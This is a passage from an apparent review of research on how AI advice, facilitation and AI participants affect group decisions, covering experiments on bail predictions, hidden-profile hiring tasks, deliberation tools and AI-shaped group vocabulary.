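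Groups sometimes overruled the AI, and when they were right to, they were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues suspect that a group rejects the AI's advice when one member is sure it is wrong, and accepts it when the members hold weak, conflicting opinions. In a small exploratory comparison, the 13 groups whose members differed most in how they weighed race and type of charge followed the AI less than the other groups (60% against 75%), but were not reliably more accurate.

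Groups were also fairer on one measure. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about White defendants, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Six other fairness comparisons showed no reliable difference, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The experiment's more important limitation for group judgement is that people in a pilot who judged these defendants without AI were right only 47.5% of the time. Condorcet's first condition therefore fails, and even a perfectly independent vote would probably have done badly. COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants in the pool. So this is an early result about a hard task, a weak AI and groups of strangers with little expertise.

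Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found nearly the opposite with logic puzzles. They had 22 students work alone with an AI and others work with it in groups of four. The AI was a mock-up that gave scripted answers to 19 puzzles, 13 right and 6 wrong. The first nine were right, to build trust. Groups were less likely than individuals to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. They finished with 75% to 79% of the puzzles right, compared with 69% for individuals with AI and 68% for the AI alone.

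Natali and colleagues also varied when groups saw the AI's advice. All the students first wrote down private answers. "AI-first" groups then saw the advice and had two minutes to discuss it, while "group-first" groups agreed on an answer before they saw the advice and then had one more minute. The AI-first groups did slightly better (79% against 75%), but their private answers had been better too (58% against 50%), and they had longer to think about the advice. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which order is better.

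The group-first sessions separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the AI more clearly. A confidence-weighted vote on the private answers would have produced 38 errors. The groups made 32 errors after discussion and 19 after consulting the AI. So discussion removed 6 errors and the step with the AI removed 13, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that deliberation with peers is the most powerful way to improve performance. All of these figures come from very few groups (six by the paper's count, although its statistics imply seven).

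### Several AIs instead of one

A possible remedy for everyone relying on the same AI is to consult several. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. People answered, read each AI's prediction and reasons, and then answered again. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of cases, but they didn't all get the same cases right. People's first answers were right 64% of the time.

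Three AIs were better than one for predicting income (73.7% accuracy against 70.6%) and dating (a median of 68% against 64%), but not reliably better for reoffending. Five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task.

These gains are small compared with what voting could achieve in theory. Three AIs that were each right 70% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would be right 78.4% of the time by majority, and five would reach 83.7%, the same as the invented panel. But Tsuchiya and Baba built all their AIs from the same 500 training cases, so the AIs probably shared many mistakes. People also didn't always follow the majority, and how often they did depended heavily on whether the AIs were unanimous. The next table covers people who had three AIs and whose own first answer conflicted with the AI majority's.

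| Task | Switched to a right majority: 3–0 | Switched to a right majority: 2–1 | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: 3–0 | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When one AI dissented, people kept many more of their right answers, but they also rejected much more good advice. With five AIs, a single dissenter again reduced how often people switched to the majority's answer, from 67% to 38% for reoffending and from 65% to 42% for dating, though the drop for income was not reliable. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that one dissenter relieves the pressure to conform.

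It is less clear that people used the dissent well. On the reoffending task, when people's first answers conflicted with the majority of five AIs, their final answers were right 67% of the time if the AIs were unanimous and 37% of the time if one dissented. When the AIs split 3–2, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones, and on two of the three tasks they became less confident. These comparisons also mix the effect of dissent with the difficulty of the case, because the disagreements came from the AIs' own predictions and were not assigned to cases at random. Tools that supply dissent on purpose also help only if people can tell whether an objection is a good one.

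Giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone made no reliable difference to accuracy or to how often people followed them.

### A second human opinion

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested whether a colleague's opinion is a better check on an AI than another AI would be. In three experiments, people decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the answers of an AI that was right about 15 of the 20. Some people also saw a second opinion on each review from workers who had judged the reviews without AI. Lu and colleagues chose workers who had agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time.

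In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions reduced overreliance on the AI and increased underreliance, and accuracy did not reliably change. When the second opinions came from the workers who agreed most often with the AI, people accepted wrong advice about 12 percentage points less often and rejected right advice about 6 points more often. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the first change raised accuracy by 3 points and the second lowered it by 4.6. At these rates, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time.

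The quality of the second opinions explains part of this disappointing result. The reported rates of agreement imply that the workers who agreed with the AI most were right about 72% of the reviews, and those who agreed least were right about 42%. When a worker from the more accurate group contradicted the AI, the AI was still right 57% of the time. When a worker from the less accurate group did, the AI was right 74% of the time, about its usual accuracy, so the contradiction was almost no evidence of an error. People still followed the AI less after either kind of contradiction.

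In the second experiment, with 516 people, some of the same opinions were labelled as the work of another AI. The label made no reliable difference to how much people relied on the first AI. This result doesn't support adding a human reviewer on the assumption that people will take a colleague's objection more seriously than an AI's.

In the third experiment, which had 336 participants, people with access to second opinions saw one only if they asked. Just over a third of them ever did. The option did not improve accuracy overall, but the result was promising for the 31 people who asked at least once and received opinions from the better workers. They accepted wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% among similar people without the option, and they did not reject right advice reliably more often. People who ask for help may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't account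 for, so this result justifies testing the idea again but not yet adopting it.

### Why the results differ

The type of task probably explains much of the conflict between the group studies. In a logic puzzle, a member who sees the solution can show the others why it is right and where the AI's reasoning fails, but nobody can demonstrate in a chat that a defendant will stay out of trouble for two years. Hiring includes both kinds of question. A panel member can prove that a candidate's licence has lapsed, but not that the candidate will get on with the team, so the panel is better placed to catch the AI's errors about licences than its errors about teamwork.

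It may also matter whether people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Natali and colleagues' students answered first, whereas Chiang and colleagues' participants saw the AI's prediction along with the case. When members write down their own answers first, the group can see any disagreement, which it might not discover if everyone started from the AI's suggestion. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether answering first makes a difference.

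Sharing responsibility could also make each member less careful. Psychologists call this social loafing, and Skitka cites an experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. In Chiang and colleagues' study, group members took less credit for right decisions than individuals did and gave more to the AI. But they did not blame the AI more for wrong decisions, so there is little sign that they used it as an excuse.

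Whether a group's greater willingness to follow the AI does harm depends on how accurate the AI is. If COMPAS had been right 80% of the time and people had followed its right and wrong predictions at the same rates as before, groups would have been right 67% of the time and individuals 60%, even though groups would still have caught fewer of its errors. Today's models would misjudge far fewer film reviews than Lu and colleagues' AI did, so on many tasks following the AI now does much less harm on average than these experiments suggest.

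A panel can make better use of its members and its AI by keeping their judgements separate at first. Suppose the five invented panel members vote before they see the AI's answer, and adopt that answer only if they split 3–2. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, the panel will be right 88.1% of the time, better than the members' vote alone (83.7%) or the AI alone (80%). It will still lose some ability to catch errors. When the AI is wrong, the panel will be right 53% of the time, compared with 84% if it had not consulted the AI.

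Real data show the same trade-off. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who has seen no AI advice breaks the tie. The simulation recombined more than 41,000 human judgements from ten existing datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

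The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. When a person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, whereas people who saw its advice switched to its answer 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer 47% of the time, while people who saw the advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time.

The tiebreakers did badly there because people and AI tended to find the same cases hard. Keeping judgements separate stops the AI from influencing people, but a misleading X-ray or a well-written CV can still fool both. Such a procedure suits a hiring panel that wants the most right decisions overall, but not one whose main job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

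## Can AI support a group's discussion without making its decision?

Groups may decide badly because their members don't share everything they know. Process support, which helps with the discussion without arguing for an answer, could draw out that knowledge while leaving the decision to the group. Researchers study this with *hidden-profile tasks*, experiments in which a group can find the best option only if its members share facts that no one else in the group knows.

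### Why groups miss what their members know

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave groups of three a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor. Each of the three candidates has ten ratings for things like publications, teaching and funding. A rating can be average, good or exceptional, and participants know that the best candidate is the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone sees the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member also sees two that the others don't. The table shows the number of exceptional ratings.

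| Ratings | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four that everyone sees | 1 | 1 | 2 | C |
| All that member 1 sees | 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| All that member 2 sees | 1 | 3 | 2 | B |
| All that member 3 sees | 2 | 1 | 3 | C |
| All ten | 4 | 3 | 3 | A |

A is the best candidate, but the members start with three different favourites. Member 1 already prefers A, though she could easily lose confidence. If she hears about the strengths of B and C but not about the exceptional rating for A that only member 3 has seen, she will count three for each candidate.

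Groups typically fail such tasks. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) reviews the reasons. One is that facts everybody knows get more chances to come up. If each member of a group of three has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three will come up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), and a fact known to only one will come up 40% of the time. Others can also confirm a shared fact, which makes it seem more reliable and encourages people to repeat it.

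Silent members make this worse. If member 1 says nothing, the other two will count at most two exceptional ratings for A, who will look like the weakest candidate. Early agreement is another problem. Members often spend the discussion negotiating between their favourites instead of examining the facts, so nobody argues for an option that had no supporters at the start.

A group may fail to find the best option even if its members share everything they know. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, people first saw part of the information about some job candidates, then read a discussion record containing all of it. They hardly ever found the best candidate if the information they saw first had favoured another. People tend to judge facts that support their first choice as better evidence than facts that contradict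 it. Faulmüller and colleagues estimate that this bias alone would make almost half of all groups fail, even if they exchanged every relevant fact. An AI that only gets members to share facts can't remove this bias.

### More facts, but no better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 1,475 people recruited to form 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Counting +1 for each favourable fact and −1 for each unfavourable one, Eldoron was the best choice with 6 points, ahead of Myloria with 2 and Cragnio with 0. But each member saw only about half of the 30 facts, and on every member's sheet Myloria came first, with 3 points against 1 or 2 for Eldoron, so all five started out favouring the same wrong city.

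Some groups had no help, and others saw a single message asking them to share what they knew. A third set had a human facilitator, who was another participant rather than a trained professional. The rest had OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons, and neither received any facts about the cities. The AI posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

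| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no help, without sending more messages. This may be because the AI often called on individual members. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators.

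The groups' decisions did not reliably change. The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.42). In the groups with the AI, 63% had mentioned enough facts for a simple count to favour Eldoron, but only 23% chose it. The extra facts barely changed even the count, which favoured Eldoron in 60% of the groups with no help. Facts about Myloria were also more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about Eldoron, as one would expect if people stuck to their first favourite. (Nobody had told participants to weigh all facts equally, so a few groups may have had good reasons to disagree with the count.)

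Participants rated the AI better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators. Some participants liked its reminders to speak, but one wrote that "it made me feel a bit pressured".

### An AI that waits for a reason to speak

Córdova and colleagues designed an AI that intervenes only when it seems useful. Their system checks the chat every ten seconds. After a new message, the model GPT-5 scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100:

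- A summary scores higher when members are discussing several things at once or asking what they have covered.
- A nudge scores higher when someone has been silent for the last eight to ten lines, or has made only general remarks.
- A *devil's advocate* message, which argues against the view that the group is settling on, scores higher when everyone agrees quickly and nobody objects.

A score falls if the AI has recently made the same kind of intervention. The system acts only on the highest of the three scores, and only if it is above 70. With scores of 65 for a summary, 78 for a nudge and 40 for a devil's advocate message, it would send the nudge. GPT-5 then writes a message of up to 75 words, and the system discards it if somebody has posted in the meantime.

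The experiment had 138 groups of three: 46 had no AI, 46 had one assistant that wrote to the whole group, and 46 had a private assistant for each member. The AI was not given the candidates' ratings or told which candidate was best. All three members voted for the best candidate in 32.6% of the groups without AI (15 of 46) and in 56.5% of the groups with each kind of assistant (26 of 46). For each kind, the odds of this result were 2.7 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28).

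This measure reflects both how well a group chooses and whether its members agree, because a group with two votes for A and one for B counts as a failure. The AI clearly increased agreement. Córdova and colleagues' odds ratios for unanimous votes imply the following results.

| Final vote | No AI | Private assistants | Shared assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
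| All for the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Unanimous groups were about as likely to be right with AI (69%) as without it (65%), so the AI mostly turned split groups into unanimous ones. That is useful to a panel that has to reach a consensus. The benefit could be much smaller for a panel that decides by majority, because some of the 23 split groups may have had two votes for A.

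### Private and shared assistants

The two arrangements did equally well on the final vote but seem to have worked differently. Compared with having no AI, private assistants roughly halved how often groups repeated facts that everyone already knew, after adjusting for how much the groups discussed. Groups with a shared assistant revealed more of the private information about the best candidate (2.3 items on average, against 1.7 without AI). Groups with private assistants revealed 1.9 items on average, which was not reliably different from groups without AI.

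Córdova and colleagues counted the members of each group who had, by the end, seen enough exceptional ratings to put A clearly first. At least two members had seen enough in 23 of the groups with a shared assistant, 18 of those without AI and only 13 of those with private assistants. Of the 26 correct decisions with private assistants, 15 came from groups where at most one member could tell from the ratings that A was best. The numbers are small and the analysis was exploratory, but the results suggest that a group can agree on the right answer while most of its members lack the evidence for it, and that those members would struggle to defend the decision later.

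People preferred the shared assistant, rating it higher on seven of eight questions, most clearly on whether they felt they were collaborating with it. Some people with private assistants disliked that each member received different messages.

Nudging people in private could still be worthwhile, because it avoids the embarrassment that some of Alsobay and colleagues' participants felt when the AI singled them out. But it makes it harder for the group to stay in control, because nobody can see what the AI tells the others. If private assistants gave one member reasons to prefer B and another reasons to prefer C, the group would see only that the two disagreed.

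### Why did only one of the two AIs help?

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two experiments' results. By a rough calculation, the AI in the city experiment changed the share of groups choosing the best option by between −23 and +6 percentage points, and the AI in the hiring experiment by between +7 and +41 (95% intervals, combining both kinds of assistant). But the experiments differed in at least nine ways.

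| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| First favourites | The same wrong city for everyone | A different candidate for each member |
| How to identify the best option | Members weigh the facts themselves | Count the exceptional ratings |
| Timing of AI messages | Every 90 seconds | When a score is above 70 |
| Devil's advocate | No | Yes |
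| What the AI knew about members' information | That it might differ | Which topics each member had ratings for (shared assistant) |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Pay | Flat fee | Bonus for the right answer |
| Success | Majority for the best option | Unanimous vote for it |

The difference in first favourites probably matters a lot. In the hiring task, one member argues for the right candidate from the start and no majority opposes her. In the city task, somebody has to abandon a favourite that everyone shares, and the research on biased judgement suggests that new facts often won't be enough to make them do so. Córdova and colleagues suggest giving all members the same wrong favourite as a harder test of their AI.

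The counting rule may matter just as much. When members know that the option with the most exceptional ratings wins, each new fact changes the score in a way nobody can dispute. By contrast, the groups choosing a city could hear that Eldoron had friendly residents and still decide that Myloria's advantages were more important.

The other explanations are plausible but have less evidence behind them. Complaints about interruptions suggest that fixed timing did some harm, but neither team compared fixed and adaptive timing on the same task. We also can't tell whether the devil's advocate helped, because every group with AI in the hiring experiment could receive all three kinds of message. A larger group has more people to hear from and persuade, and a newer model may write better summaries, but neither team varied group size or the model. Since Alsobay and colleagues have released their software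 and data, repeating their experiment with a newer model would be a fairly easy first step.

Both experiments also leave out much of what makes real meetings difficult. The participants were strangers who typed to each other for about ten minutes and had nothing to gain by hiding a fact. Colleagues on a hiring panel have ranks, alliances and favourites, and must keep working together afterwards. Their decision has no correct answer to check it against. Even when they all know the same facts, they may still disagree about whether teaching matters more than funding, and neither experiment tested whether an AI can help with that kind of disagreement. Córdova and colleagues mention one more realistic experiment, in which professionals from the same company developed product ideas. Teams with an AI "teammate" did not perform significantly better than teams without one.

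### When the AI supplies arguments or answers

Content support goes further, because the AI contributes its own arguments, drafts or votes. Having the AI play devil's advocate is a mild form of this. People who play this role often argue unconvincingly because they don't believe what they are saying. They may also worry about annoying their colleagues, a problem an AI doesn't have because it has no standing in the group to lose.

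In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of an AI devil's advocate with 120 groups that had to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Every group saw one AI's prediction, and most groups also had a second AI (GPT-3.5) as devil's advocate. Depending on the version, the second AI argued against either the first AI's prediction or the group's initial majority. It either posted three objections at the start or joined in throughout, replying whenever someone's analysis supported the view it opposed.

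Only the version that argued against the first AI throughout the discussion raised accuracy. The evidence is weak (*p* = 0.047), because testing four versions gives up to a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong even if none works. No version reliably stopped groups from following wrong predictions. The improvement came mainly from the kinds of defendant that the first AI had learned about in training, rather than from those it judged least accurately, where objections would have been most valuable.

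Groups with the successful version of the devil's advocate had the longest discussions, but their members gave their own performance the lowest ratings. They also thought less of their teammates' contributions than members of groups without a devil's advocate did. An employer that picked a tool by asking staff which they liked would probably reject the one that helped. Participants were also annoyed when the devil's advocate repeated itself.

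An AI devil's advocate might be more useful to a junior member who disagrees with her superiors. One such participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another saw no point in the extra effort if the outcome stayed the same.

A follow-up, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), compared an AI that wrote its own counterarguments with one that could also take a private message from the dissenting member, reword it and present it as its own. The second method often left participants feeling less safe and less satisfied, even though it conveys a human view and so seems more respectful of people's control. Participants may have felt this way because everyone in a small group with a single dissenter can guess who sent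 the message.

The *Habermas Machine*, an AI from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes the text that a group agrees on. In the process described in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), each member first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Members criticise the winning statement, the system repeats the process with their criticisms, and they vote on the revised versions.

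*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports research with 5,734 participants. People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The AI's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while its revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight.

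People keep the formal authority, since they write the opinions and criticisms and cast the real votes, but the simulated election removes most of the options before they vote. If the system wrote 32 drafts and showed the group 4, it would have halved the list three times, leaving the members to halve it twice more to choose one.

The rule for picking the winning statement also matters. Suppose that four of five members would give statement X a 9 out of 10 and the fifth would give it a 1, while all five would give statement Y a 6. X wins if the rule uses the average score, but Y wins if the rule protects the least satisfied member. Tessler and colleagues reasonably present this choice as a strength, because designers can set the rule openly. But the group has control only if it chooses the rule or at least knows what it is.

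Critics also question the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for agreement may conflict with people reasoning together freely, which is what Habermas himself cared about. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. These objections matter less for a hiring panel that must choose someone by a deadline than for citizens debating the voting age. The citizens may gain more from understanding their disagreement than from a statement that plays it down.

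The most direct kind of content support gives the AI a vote. *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) formed ten committees, each with two English teachers and an AI, to rank three school essays. A scoring model supplied the AI's opinions, and a hidden human operator controlled when it spoke. The teachers valued its opinion and thought it made the result more objective, but they treated it as a secondary member because it couldn't follow the discussion or build on what they said. Current models follow conversations far better. With three equal votes, the AI would decide the result whenever the teachers disagreed and it sided with one of them.

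### Is process support neutral?

An AI can steer a group without expressing any opinion. With the three members and three candidates in the first table, for example, it could do this by prompting only one member to share her private ratings.

| Who shares | Member 1's count favours | Member 2's count favours | Member 3's count favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | A | A and B tie | A |
| Member 2 | A and B tie | B | B and C tie |
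| Member 3 | A | B and C tie | C |

Prompting member 1 puts A ahead, prompting member 2 puts B ahead, and prompting member 3 leaves the group divided. The AI has stated no facts about any candidate and may have no information about which one its choice helps. Given enough time, the other members might speak as well, but a group that is ready to agree may stop before they do.

Summaries also involve choices. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) supports using AI in public deliberation but warns that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. Even a complete and accurate summary can favour an option through its format. Córdova and colleagues instruct their AI to list how many exceptional ratings the group has mentioned for each candidate. In their task, the candidate with the most such ratings is by definition the best, so the summary comes close to identifying the winner. On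 a real panel, the same format would implicitly give every criterion equal weight. A candidate with four strengths might look like the obvious choice over one with three, even if those three matter more. The group can also start using the words and concepts from an AI's summaries in its discussion.

The same AI starts giving content support when it plays devil's advocate. Its instructions are to pick a rival candidate and give "strong reasons" for them, using facts from the discussion, so the AI decides which rival to defend. It could avoid making that choice by asking the group, "What is the best case for each of the other two?"

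A panel can reduce the steering by fixing the procedure before it sees any candidates. The AI could ask every member the same questions, quote their answers instead of paraphrasing them, and post everything where everyone can read it. Members could list their facts before anyone names a favourite. But the AI could then no longer adapt to the conversation, and that ability may be partly why it helped the groups in the hiring experiment.

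## How does an AI participant change what a group agrees on?

An AI that takes part in a hiring panel's meeting can influence the discussion without recommending anyone, by supplying the words the panel uses to describe candidates. Someone who has spent twelve years at one firm could be called "loyal" or "set in her ways", and the phrase the panel picks up will affect the rest of the discussion. The AI can also change what the panel spends its time on.

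### Agreeing on a description

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how groups settle on shared wording when some members are AI agents. Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds of a game. In every round, the software paired members at random, and each wrote one English sentence describing the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were in meaning. The human members earned more for higher scores. They knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many or which ones.

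The table shows the average similarity of the members' sentences in the last round, where 1 would mean that everyone's sentence had the same meaning.

| AI agents' share of the group | People | AI agents | Final agreement | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
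| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

Chen and colleagues describe three outcomes, depending on the share of AI agents in the group. When there are only a few agents, they adapt to the people's wording and help the group converge on it. When agents make up a third or a half of the group, people and agents favour different wordings, and neither side adapts enough for the group to agree. When agents are a large majority, the group agrees on the agents' wording.

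The two groups that agreed most settled on very different descriptions. In the group with 12.5% agents, the common words included "rabbit" and "sit". In the group with 75%, they included "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The first group scored 0.80 and the second 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how far a description compared the shape to something in the real world. Measuring only how well each group agreed would not have shown this difference.

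The agents influenced the group's vocabulary well before they were a majority. When they made up 33.3% of the group, their contribution to the final words was 60.7%, according to the paper, adjusted for group size so that 50% would mean each agent contributed as much as each person. This score means that each agent used the surviving words about 1.5 times as often as each person did while those words were first spreading. Without the adjustment, the agents' share would be roughly 44%, still more than a third. Their adjusted score for the underlying ideas was only about 36%, so at this stage they were supplying words more than ideas. In the group with 75% agents, their score for ideas reached 100%.

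Each row of the table comes from a single group. Its 24 members influenced one another for 40 rounds, so they aren't 24 independent observations, and the paper's very small *p*-values overstate how certain the differences are. Exact thresholds read from the table would be especially unreliable. For example, one AI on a panel with five people is 17% of the group, which falls between a share that increased agreement and a share that reduced it.

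People also compromise much more easily on how to describe a shape than on which person to choose. Players in the game earned money for matching their partner and lost nothing by giving up "rabbit" for "triangle". A panel member who thinks the wrong candidate is about to get the job has a reason to hold out. The experiment is therefore evidence about where a group's words come from, and only indirectly about what the group decides.

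### Why people moved more than the agents

The agents had two advantages. They all ran on the same model, so their first descriptions were far more alike than the people's. They also took up less of their partners' wording in the first 20 rounds than people did.

A simple calculation shows why moving less gives a member more influence. Suppose that the five people on the hiring panel and an AI each start with a score for a candidate. They talk in pairs, and after each conversation both move some fraction of the way towards the other's score. If they continue until they all agree, the result is a weighted average of their starting scores, in which each member's weight is 1 divided by the fraction that the member moves. If each person moves 20% of the way and the AI moves 4%, each person has a weight of 5 and the AI has a weight of 25, as much as the five people together. If the people start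 at 60 and the AI at 80, they will settle on 70. Had the AI moved as readily as everyone else, they would have settled on 63. (These numbers are invented.)

This calculation always ends in agreement, so it can't explain the groups that failed to agree. Unlike scores, descriptions such as "a sitting rabbit" and a list of triangles don't have a midpoint.

Chen and colleagues tested their explanation by changing how the agents behaved in further groups, where agents always made up a third of the members. The last column divides the agents' influence on ideas by their influence on words.

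| Agents | Final agreement | Ideas ÷ words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate their partners | No reliable change | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their own wording | 9.6% lower | 1.30 |
| Running on a weaker model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

Stubborn agents made it harder for the group to agree but had more influence on its ideas relative to its words. Agents running on the weaker model changed their wording more from round to round. This gave people less to converge on, and they mostly converged among themselves. These extra groups also make the drop in agreement at 33.3% more believable, since it appeared in all three groups that used the stronger model. Both models are now old, and newer ones might hold a position more steadily or imitate people better, depending on their instructions.

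Several AI agents that use the same words can also seem like a majority. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 3% of participants who talked with one agent reported feeling pressure to change their opinion, compared with 20% of those who talked with five.

### Do people resist wording that comes from an AI?

After the game, Chen and colleagues showed participants some of their partners' sentences and asked who had written each one and whether they would adopt it. People were less willing to adopt sentences they believed an AI had written, by about half a point on a five-point scale. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 75% agents, although participants there agreed less with the final description than those in the group with 12.5% did. They seem to have gone along with wording they didn't much like because it had become the norm, though only six people were in that group.

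Such resistance protects a group only if its members can tell what came from the AI. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked on tasks by text chat in groups of three, some of which included AI agents posing as people. Participants identified 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also took 28% of the human teammates for AI, so they did little better than guessing. A panel will usually know that an AI is taking part in its meeting, but is less likely to know which of a colleague's arguments came from a chatbot consulted beforehand.

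Hidden AI teammates can also change the tone of a discussion. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) compared groups of three people with groups of two people and an AI. On a creative task, discussion quality on a standardised scale was 0.12 in the all-human groups, 0.71 with a supportive AI and −0.74 with a contrarian one.

### When the AI's words and topics spread

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments on whether an AI affects how people talk to each other. In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT either warm, so that it often used words like "sorry", or formal, so that it often used words like "regarding". Each person then had a five-minute face-to-face interview with a researcher who didn't know which version they had used.

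People who have worked on the same complaints will share some vocabulary anyway. To allow for this, Riedl and colleagues compared the words each person spoke with the words their own chatbot had used, and then with the words the other version of the chatbot had shown to somebody else. The average overlap was 3.00 words per utterance with the person's own chatbot and 2.79 with the other version (*p* = 0.02), a difference of about one word for every five utterances. The effect is small, but it appeared in a later conversation with another person, without the AI.

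The second experiment is more like a meeting. Twenty teams of three or four people had 40 minutes on a video call to find the hidden rules in a puzzle about treasure chests. A recorded voice, either human or robotic, was introduced as an AI "Puzzle Master" and gave a clue every few minutes. Some teams got useful clues and others got misleading or irrelevant ones.

Teams talked more about whatever the AI had just mentioned, even when its clues were unhelpful. They also took up some of its vocabulary. After the AI used a term for one of the puzzle's main elements, the share of the team's mentions of that element that used the AI's term rose by 6 percentage points on average. The rise was 15 points when the AI was helpful and had a human voice, and about zero when it was unhelpful and sounded robotic. Before a misleading clue that included the word "gems", one team had called the gems "diamonds"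 in all seven of its mentions. It said "gem" in all of the next eight. Another team trusted its AI but kept its own word, "heartbreak", for what the AI called a "quadruple bypass".

Most participants (77%) didn't consider the AI part of their team, and those who got bad clues rated it as less trustworthy, so distrust didn't stop the AI from influencing what they paid attention to. The task partly explains this, since a team that is stuck on a puzzle has good reason to discuss any clue it gets, and the title "Puzzle Master" may have given the AI more authority. A human giving the same clues might have had the same effect. Riedl and colleagues accept that even a printed instruction sheet would probably influence people's language, but point out that somebody can check a sheet before the group sees it.

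Attention matters because a group has a limited amount of it. Suppose the hiring panel has an hour to discuss five candidates, or 12 minutes each. If the AI mentions a gap in one candidate's CV and the panel spends 20 minutes on it, only 10 minutes remain for each of the others. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), AI facilitators shifted groups' money towards particular charities without changing how much the members agreed overall.

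AI can also influence a panel through what its members write before they meet. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about social questions, some with biased AI suggestions. The attitudes of those who received the suggestions moved towards the AI's position, and most of them were unaware of the influence. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that people who wrote political opinions with AI help seemed more opinionated and more competent to readers. A panel member who drafts her notes with AI might therefore have more influence than her actual view deserves.

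### Following the AI and still feeling in charge

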